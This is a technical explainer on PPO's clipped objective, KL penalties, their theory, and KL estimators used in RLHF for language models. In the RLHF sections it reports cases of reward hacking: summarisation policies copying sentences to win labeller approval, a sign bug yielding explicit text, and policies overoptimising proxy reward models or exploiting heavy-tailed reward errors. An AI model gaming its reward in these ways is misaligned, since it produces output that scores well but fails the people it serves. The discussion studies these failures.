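PPO removes TRPO's constraint and changes the surrogate objective so that it stops increasing when the probability ratio moves far from 1. An ordinary gradient optimiser can then carry out the whole update without a Fisher matrix, a conjugate gradient loop or a line search. However, PPO lacks TRPO's final check on how far the policy has moved.

### The clipped objective

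PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \min\big( \rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t \big) \right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function sets any ratio outside the interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ to the nearest endpoint. The clipping range $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bounds, which stood for the largest advantage. A common value is 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

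Inside the interval, the two terms are equal and the sample counts exactly as it does in the plain surrogate. Outside it, the effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Ratio | Advantage | Plain term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the ratio |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the ratio |
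| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |

The gradient is zero when a good action has already become much more likely, or a bad one much less likely. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient is nonzero and pushes the ratio back.

Without the minimum, the gradient would be zero whenever the ratio was outside the clipping range, whether the advantage was positive or negative. If a good action had fallen to 0.7 of its old probability, its own sample would not push that probability back up. The ratio can move the wrong way like this because every sample's gradient changes the same weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on every robot task they used.

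In the earlier example with two equally likely actions and advantages of ±0.1, the plain surrogate rose in a straight line all the way to $p = 1$. The clipped objective follows that line up to $p = 0.6$, where the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and is flat from there on. Every $p$ from 0.6 to 1 therefore maximises the clipped objective, including the greedy policy at $p = 1$.

At $p = 0.6$ the KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.02, twice TRPO's usual limit. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues found that the clipped objective peaked at about the same divergence in the first update on the one-legged hopper task.

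### The training loop

PPO's efficiency depends on taking many gradient steps on each batch. In the robot experiments, the program ran the policy for 2,048 environment steps, estimated the advantages and stored the probability of every action taken. It then split the batch into 32 minibatches of 64 samples, took one gradient step on each, and went through the whole batch ten times. The stored probabilities stayed fixed in the denominator of the ratio for all 320 gradient steps. The updated policy then collected the next batch. A run of one million environment steps contained about 488 of these rounds, or roughly 156,000 gradient steps.

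The Atari experiments used more conservative settings. Eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps each, and three passes over this data in minibatches of 256 gave only 12 gradient steps per batch. The clipping range started at 0.1 and shrank to zero over training.

A network that shares layers between the policy and the value estimate needs a combined objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$$

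The middle term is the error of the value prediction, and $S$ is the policy's entropy. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so rewarding it encourages exploration. The Atari runs used $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$.

### The adaptive KL penalty

The PPO paper also contains a second objective, closer to TRPO's theory:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \rho_t A_t - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \right]$$

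TRPO avoided a penalty because its coefficient, $\beta$, was hard to set, so PPO adjusts $\beta$ automatically. After each update, PPO measures the average divergence $d$ and compares it with a target. It halves $\beta$ if $d$ is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles $\beta$ if $d$ is more than 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, $\beta$ stays the same when $d$ is between about 0.0067 and 0.015.

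The correction applies only to the next batch, so an update that overshoots the target is kept. TRPO's line search would have shortened it. Schulman and colleagues report that large misses were rare and that $\beta$ adapted quickly. They chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by trial, but found that the results did not depend much on them.

### How the two objectives compared in 2017

These are the full results of the robot ablation described earlier:

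| Limit | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| | $\epsilon$ = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| | $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| | $\beta$ = 1 | 0.71 |
| | $\beta$ = 3 | 0.72 |
| | $\beta$ = 10 | 0.69 |

Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored highest in the paper's comparison and was largely adopted by the field, but the evidence for choosing it over a KL penalty is weak. It beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, while changing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.12. The paper does not report how much the averages would vary with other random seeds, and later controlled comparisons found that code details outside the objective also affect such scores.

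Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, against A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER (actor-critic with experience replay), which also learns from past experience. Measured by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO did best on 30 games, ACER on 18 and A2C on one. Measured by average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER did best on 28, PPO on 19 and A2C on one, with one tie. PPO learned faster on most games, but ACER more often ended with the better policy. Some of the final differences were large, with PPO scoring 9,929 to ACER's 50 on Kangaroo but 2,933 to ACER's 37,802 on Gopher. Schulman and colleagues favour PPO on Atari partly because it is much simpler than ACER.

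### Why clipping does not define a trust region

Clipping only flattens the objective for certain samples after their ratios have left the interval. Unlike a trust region, it does not rule out policies that are too far from the old one.

Every ratio equals 1 when an update begins, so the first gradient step is an ordinary policy gradient step, and $\epsilon$ does not affect its size. If the learning rate is too high, this step can move many ratios well beyond 1.2. The samples that have gone too far then have zero gradient, so the objective does not pull them back. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, note that a policy can therefore step arbitrarily far outside the region where the gradient is non-zero and never return.

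Small steps do not solve the problem, because the samples share weights. Suppose the policy in two states depends on one weight $x$, which starts at zero. The probability of the better action is a logistic function of $x$ in the first state and the same function of $x/10$ in the second, so both probabilities start at 50%. When $x$ reaches 0.41, the better action in the first state has a probability of 60% and a ratio of 1.2, and that state's samples stop contributing to the gradient. The second state's samples still contribute, and they keep raising $x$ until it reaches about 4.1. By then, the better action in the first state has a probability of 98% and a ratio of almost 2, and the KL divergence there is about 1.35.

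Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped sample's ratio away from 1, a small enough step along it takes the ratio further from 1. This is common because similar samples have similar gradients. The condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum make such movement more likely, since they continue partly in the direction of earlier gradients. On almost all the robot tasks, the largest ratios exceeded 4.

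Even if the sampled ratios stayed inside the interval, the KL divergence could still be arbitrarily large. For example, if the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the batch contains only the first action, a new policy of (0.4, 0.6, 0) leaves the sampled ratio at 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite. In tasks with many states, a batch often contains only one action from each state, so there are no ratios to clip for the other actions.

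Even if clipping kept every action's ratio within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 in every state, the policy would have no useful guarantee. The total variation distance would be at most 0.1, so TRPO's theorem would apply, but with the values used earlier its penalty would again be 396, too large for any surrogate gain to offset.

Clipping does restrain the policy in practice. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios and divergences grew much larger, and training failed on all their robot tasks. How far the policy moves depends on the clipping range $\epsilon$, the learning rate, the number of passes and the optimiser, and a given $\epsilon$ may not produce the best distance. Tan and colleagues treated the whole change made by a PPO update as one step and multiplied it by a tuned factor. Compared with a heavily tuned PPO, this raised performance by 5–10%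 on two groups of tasks but did not help on a third.

### A repair: Truly PPO

Wang and colleagues suggest two changes to the objective. One, called rollback, replaces the flat part with a slope in the opposite direction, so a sample's contribution falls as its ratio moves further outside the interval. With a rollback strength of 0.3, a sample with ratio 1.3 and advantage +1 contributes 1.17 instead of 1.2. The sample's gradient pushes its ratio back towards the interval, although the rest of the batch can outweigh it.

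The other change makes the KL divergence in the sampled state, not the ratio of the sampled action, decide when to intervene. Truly PPO combines the two ideas:

$$L_t = \rho_t A_t - \begin{cases} \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}} & \text{if } D_{\text{KL}} \ge \delta \text{ and } \rho_t A_t \ge A_t \\ \alpha\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This KL penalty applies only when the policy has moved too far in that state and the sample's own term has improved. The constant $\alpha\delta$ has no gradient, so inside the trust region the gradient is that of the plain surrogate.

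The paper proves that this update never lowers the return if it uses the largest divergence in any state, finds the exact maximiser, and sets $\alpha$ to TRPO's constant $C$. The proof shows that TRPO's theoretical penalised update then also solves the new problem, so the guarantee comes with the same extremely small steps. The theorem does not cover the algorithm used in the robot experiments, which set $\alpha = 5$, far below the 39,600 calculated earlier for $C$, and used the divergence in each sampled state instead of the largest in any state.

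As a heuristic, it performed well. The robot tests averaged ten runs per task, and the scores below are average rewards over the last 40% of training episodes:

| Task | PPO | Truly PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 6,857 | 4,254 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 94 | 107 |
| Half cheetah | 4,600 | 5,159 | 1,840 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,264 | 2,757 |
| Walker | 3,276 | 4,085 | 3,432 |

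Truly PPO beat PPO on five of the six tasks, though several of the gaps are small. On the walker, it reached a reward of 3,000 after 244,000 steps, while PPO took 454,000. TRPO, which enforces its limit most strictly, did best on the swimmer and beat both PPO and Truly PPO on the reacher, but did far worse on the half cheetah and the humanoid. A stricter limit therefore did not reliably produce a better policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRPO's second-order calculations become inaccurate when there are many action dimensions.

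### Mirror learning

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, defend PPO in a different way: they prove that an update can improve the policy without keeping it inside a trust region. They rewrite the clipped objective as the plain surrogate minus a term they call the drift. In each state, PPO's drift is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[ \max\big(0,\; (\rho - \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon))\, A\big) \right]$$

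PPO's clipped objective equals the unclipped objective minus a penalty called the drift. With a clipping range of 0.2, a sample with ratio 1.3 and advantage +1 adds 0.1 to the drift, and one with ratio 0.7 and advantage +1 adds nothing. The drift is never negative, and for a policy close enough to the old one, the drift and its gradient are both zero. According to a theorem in *Mirror Learning: A Unifying Framework of Policy Optimisation*, any update of this form never lowers the return, and repeating it leads to an optimal policy.

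The old policy scores zero in every state because its average advantage and drift are both zero. If the action probabilities can be chosen separately in each state, the policy that maximises the score must score at least zero in each one. Since the drift is never negative, this new policy's expected advantage must be at least zero in every state. By the performance difference lemma, its return is then at least as high as the old policy's, however far the policy has moved.

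The analysis above assumes exact advantages, an exact maximiser, and a sampling distribution that covers every state. PPO in practice has none of these. It estimates advantages from a batch, and its weights are shared, so it cannot change the action probabilities in one state without affecting others. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) points out that PPO's maximisation step consists of $N$ gradient steps with learning rate $\alpha$ and a cap $c$ on the size of the gradient, so the weights stay within a distance $N\alpha c of their old values. Limiting the weights is not the same as limiting the action probabilities, as the natural gradient already showed, but it may produce some of the effects that people attribute to clipping.

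The theorem is also too general to explain why clipping helps. A drift of zero satisfies its conditions, so greedy policy iteration with no limit on how far the policy moves has the same guarantee. A limit is needed because of estimation errors and shared weights, and the theorem assumes that neither is present.

The adaptive KL penalty falls outside Kuba and colleagues' framework because doubling or halving $\beta$ makes the penalty jump, while a fixed penalty qualifies. They argue that this explains why the adaptive version failed in practice. The 2017 scores do not support this explanation, since the best adaptive penalty scored 0.74, slightly above the best fixed penalty and above clipping with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Kuba and colleagues' own experiments used three small games with one run per method, and did not test PPO's clipping as a drift.

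### Proofs of convergence

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives two convergence proofs for variants of PPO, showing that repeated updates approach the best possible policy. Both start from the observation that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a weighted hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. The sign of the advantage is the label, its size is the weight, and $\epsilon$ is the margin.

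Their theorem covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. The return converges to the optimum with probability one if the advantages are exact, each batch contains at most one action per state, and every state-action pair appears infinitely often. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

The neural-network theorem bounds the gap between the optimum and the best policy found in $T$ rounds. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The last policy may not be the best one.

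Huang and colleagues changed PPO's update to make the proof possible. Like MPO, their algorithm first computes target probabilities by exponentially reweighting the old ones, here using mirror descent. It then trains the policy network by regression to match those targets on actions drawn uniformly at random. Standard PPO instead applies the clipped gradient directly to the network's weights, using only actions the policy chose.

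The proof also requires very wide two-layer networks, a finite set of actions, and a bound on how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the current policy does. The bound fails if the current policy never reaches a state that the optimal policy visits, so requiring it excludes much of the difficulty of exploration. The theorem also doesn't cover the robot tasks, because their actions are continuous torques.

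It follows that the clipping range $\epsilon$ affects only the constant factor in the convergence bound, while the mirror descent step size determines the convergence rate. This fits the earlier point that $\epsilon$ does not control how far a single step goes. The result is of little help in choosing between $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$ for a run of fixed length, where constants matter.

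Huang and colleagues also suggest that PPO is robust because a value network is most likely to get the sign of an advantage wrong when the advantage is close to zero, and such samples have little weight in the objective. They assume a good value network and did not test this explanation separately in their experiments.

### Clipping as a KL penalty that varies by sample

The 2017 paper presented clipping and the KL penalty as alternatives. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that the gradient of the clipped objective can take the form of a penalised one:

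$$\nabla L^{\text{CLIP}} = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \rho_t A_t + \beta_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The coefficient $\beta_t$ is $-\rho_t A_t$ when clipping removes a sample's gradient, and zero otherwise. The program treats $\beta_t$ as a constant when differentiating. For a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1, $\beta_t$ is −1.3. The surrogate term contributes 1.3 times the gradient of the log-probability and the added term contributes −1.3 times it, so the two cancel. The identity holds throughout training, except when a ratio is exactly on a clipping boundary, 0.8 or 1.2.

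The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one contains $-\log \pi_\theta$, so penalising it with a positive coefficient $\beta$ adds $\beta \log \pi_\theta$ to the objective for each sampled action. In the identity, the coefficient of $\log \pi_\theta$ has the opposite sign for good actions that have become too likely. The identity also uses the log-probability of one sampled action instead of the divergence over all actions, and a single log-ratio is not a distance. Although the identity is exact, it therefore does not show that clipping limits the KL divergence. Rewriting the objective this way also does not prevent the runaway ratios in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

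Colletti and Holzinger ran both forms on seven tasks with five seeds each, and the final returns matched to the last printed digit, as they should when the gradients are equal. The comparison with ordinary KL penalties, which use one coefficient for the whole batch, is more informative:

| Task | Clipping | Fixed $\beta$ | Adaptive $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,193 | 16 | 159 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 342 | 553 |
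| Half cheetah | 1,955 | 2,111 | 2,207 |
| Hopper | 2,598 | 2,616 | 2,236 |
| Walker | 3,717 | 3,995 | 3,639 |

Colletti and Holzinger attribute the collapse on the ant and humanoid tasks to the penalty's single coefficient, because a penalty strong enough to restrain a few runaway samples also restrains all the others. This is plausible, but they tuned each method on three other tasks, so poor tuning could account for part of the gap. On the remaining robot tasks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

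The identity is most useful for designing new objectives. Clipping corresponds to a coefficient that jumps from zero to its full value at the boundary, and a designer could replace the jump with a gradual increase or let the coefficient depend on the age of the data. Colletti and Holzinger do not determine which of these choices would preserve a guarantee of improvement.

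## The KL penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point

Unlike the KL terms in TRPO and PPO, the penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) measures distance from the reference model. RLHF trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

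The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the objective falls as the model moves away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, one nat of KL divergence (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms) lowers the objective as much as losing 0.1 of reward.

### The exact optimum

This objective has a known solution for each prompt. Writing the reward as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lets the two terms merge into one:

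$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so divide it by its total, $Z$, to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

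Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, A keeps its weight of 0.9 and B's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^2$, about 0.74. Rescaling gives 55% and 45%. Other values of $\beta$ move the policy by very different amounts:

| $\beta$ | Probability of B | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
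| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Adding a constant to every reward changes only $Z$, so only differences in reward matter. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser for this objective. DPO, the subject of the next section, uses the formula for the optimum to avoid the reinforcement-learning loop.

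### From Ziegler to InstructGPT

The penalty came from KL-control, a branch of control theory. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces it through work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who used it to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human comparisons. Their labellers chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict the choices, and PPO maximised

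$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, this modified reward equals the objective above.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety, as an entropy bonus does, and it keeps the policy where the reward model's predictions are valid. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, the penalty also helped define the task, because labellers judged the style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

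Two training runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left( \frac{D_{\text{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2 \right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

A batch can change $\beta$ by at most 2%, whereas PPO's own adaptive penalty doubles or halves it. The KL targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, over continuations of 24 tokens. Ten nats is enough for a policy to always give a kind of response that the reference model would give about once in 22,000 attempts. The summarisation tasks used fixed $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.03.

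A slow controller can react too late. In an ablation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO used an adaptive KL coefficient starting at 0.05. Its reward rose at first and then fell, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much larger KL.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, which was trained with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.02. Its reference model had been trained on human-written demonstrations. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the training program could apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in next-token training on pretraining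 text, because RLHF had lowered scores on some public language tests. Raising $\beta$ even a hundredfold did not fully restore those scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

### How much protection the penalty gives

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors even with the KL penalty in place, as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models did. The model trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick to do. Copying did make the summaries accurate, but the penalty cannot correct a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong behaviour.

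A coding error in the same project reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, and the penalty kept that text fluent without preventing the explicit content.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising an imperfect reward. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, so the true score was always available. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels and then trained policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted the curve

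$$d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher.

Gao and colleagues found less benefit in the penalty itself, which raised the proxy score at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold score. In their setup it worked like early stopping, although they warned that the result might depend on the settings. On this evidence, the penalty helps only by limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model.

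Recent work on resetting the reference model suggests that the outcome of training depends on the path of optimisation as well as on the objective's optimum. Each reset makes the current policy the new reference. Repeating the optimisation $k$ times multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ each time, which gives the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirms experimentally that resets and a lower $\beta$ are equivalent in the reward model's score, but reports a significantly higher true reward with resets. The formula for the optimum cannot explain this difference, so the paper looks for an explanation in the dynamics of optimisation.

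### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Policies within any KL limit above zero can then have arbitrarily high average reward.

Suppose the reference model produces a response with a reward of at least $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A reward of a million or more then has probability $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least 1,000 to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.02 nats, because the policy is unchanged 99.9% of the time. If a reward of at least $t$ had probability $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would increase the divergence by about 1,000 nats. The closed-form optimum is also undefined in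 the heavy-tailed $1/t^2$ case, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

High reward is harmless if it reflects real quality, so the version of the theorem that shows harm needs more conditions. It treats the reward as true utility plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. If the error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty raises true utility.

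Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme inputs to open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a risk for possible future rewards. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and training will rarely sample a response with a probability of $10^{-12}$. This failure cannot occur with bounded rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, or 0.1 at 0.02 nats.

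### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL between two language models is out of reach. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Training programs estimate the divergence from the responses that the policy has generated. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three formulas that have become standard. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

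$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

The first follows directly from the definition. It is right on average but noisy, and often negative although the true divergence never is. The second is never negative, and it is close to correct on average when the two policies are similar. The third adds $w - 1$ to $k_1$. Since $w$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples, the addition leaves the average unchanged while cancelling much of the noise. Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions, with bias and standard deviation given here as multiples of the true KL:

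| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Spread, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Spread, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

$k_3$ looks like the best of the three estimators for measuring the divergence. It became the usual choice in GRPO, which adds the penalty to the loss, so the software differentiates it. Ziegler and colleagues had instead put the penalty in the reward, which the software treats as a fixed number.

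### The right value with the wrong gradient

The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the formula being averaged and through the samples it is averaged over. Its gradient therefore has two parts. For any estimator $k$ with the correct average,

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \nabla k \right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ k\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \right]$$

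Automatic differentiation computes only the first part, because it cannot differentiate through sampling. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the gradient this leaves for each estimator when the samples come from the current policy.

The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline cancels out of the policy gradient, so using $k_1$ as a loss adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference. The gradient of $k_2$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \nabla \log \pi$, which averages to exactly the intended gradient, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence itself. The gradient of $k_3$ is $(1-w)\nabla \log \pi$, which averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

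The two-response example gives the sizes. The reference model still has probabilities of 90% and 10%, the current policy has 50% for each, and the gradient is with respect to the log-odds of B:

| Quantity | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 0.51 | 0 |
| $k_2$ as a loss | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| $k_3$ as a loss | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Both versions of the divergence pull the policy towards the reference model, but once there is a reward, the policy settles at a different point under each. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of B is 45% under the intended objective and 59% under the reversed one. Tang and Munos call the $k_3$ loss a bug because its restraining effect comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise.

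*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a combined estimator, "k3+", which has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$. It also notes that the $k_2$ gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper for a model released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, corrects this by multiplying $k_3$ for each token by the probability ratio between the current policy and the rollout policy. When the two policies are equal, the ratio is 1 and the value does not change, but the ratio's own gradient supplies the missing part. In the example, this adds 0.15 to 0.40, giving 0.55.

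The report's main criticism of the uncorrected loss concerns tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. If a token's probability is 10% under the reference model and 0.1% under the current policy, then $w = 100$, and a sample of that token pushes its log-probability up with a weight of 99, compared with 4.6 under $k_2$. DeepSeek introduced the correction alongside three other measures against instability, so its separate effect is hard to judge.

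Correcting each token still leaves an error over a whole response, because an early token changes the contexts in which the model chooses later tokens, and so changes the later divergences. Tang and Munos show that a loss that adds up separate token penalties ignores this effect. Putting $k_1$ in the reward handles it correctly, because the policy gradient then includes the penalties that follow each token when updating that token's probability. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) instead reduces the noise by using the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, rather than only the sampled token.

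### Does the error matter in training?

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$, the $k_3$ loss and the correct gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to its reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two much further apart at the start. In that experiment, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the $k_3$ loss made little progress.

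Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four configurations on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimator and placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
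| $k_3$ in the loss | Reversed KL for each token | Stable |

Training collapsed at every $\beta$ with $k_3$ in the reward, so an unbiased estimate of the value did not prevent collapse. Of the two stable choices, $k_1$ in the reward did better. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain, while for Llama it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

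The gradient error alone may not explain the size of these gains. The same $\beta$ may restrain the model more in one configuration than in the other, and Shah and colleagues also found that weaker penalties gave higher scores. A fairer test would compare the configurations at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did.

The best estimator may also depend on the type of model. Diffusion language models refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only $k_2$ gave stable learning in its experiments with these models. With $k_1$, the estimated KL fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably.

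### Setting β to zero

Many recipes for training on verifiable rewards leave the penalty out, partly because a checking program is harder to exploit than a reward model. Leaving it out also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory and run it on every response.

Another reason to drop the penalty is that reasoning training is meant to change the model a great deal. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe for such training, omits it for this reason. If the reward is 0 or 1, a policy can gain at most 1, so a penalty on the whole response outweighs any possible gain once the KL exceeds $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, that limit is 20 nats. Spread over 24 tokens, 20 nats permits a large change in every choice, but over 5,000 tokens it is only 0.004 nats per token, so a coefficient that suits short answers can be very restrictive for long ones.

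The experiments on mathematics mostly favour a weak penalty. Shah and colleagues' scores fell as $\beta$ rose, both with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. DeepSeek likewise reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics, but that other domains benefit from different strengths. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned reasoning, tool use and general tasks in one stage, and a model graded the general tasks, so the policy could still exploit part of its reward, which the penalty is meant to limit. For reasoning, the reward included a length penalty and a language-consistency term, which discourage particular kinds of drift without restricting others.

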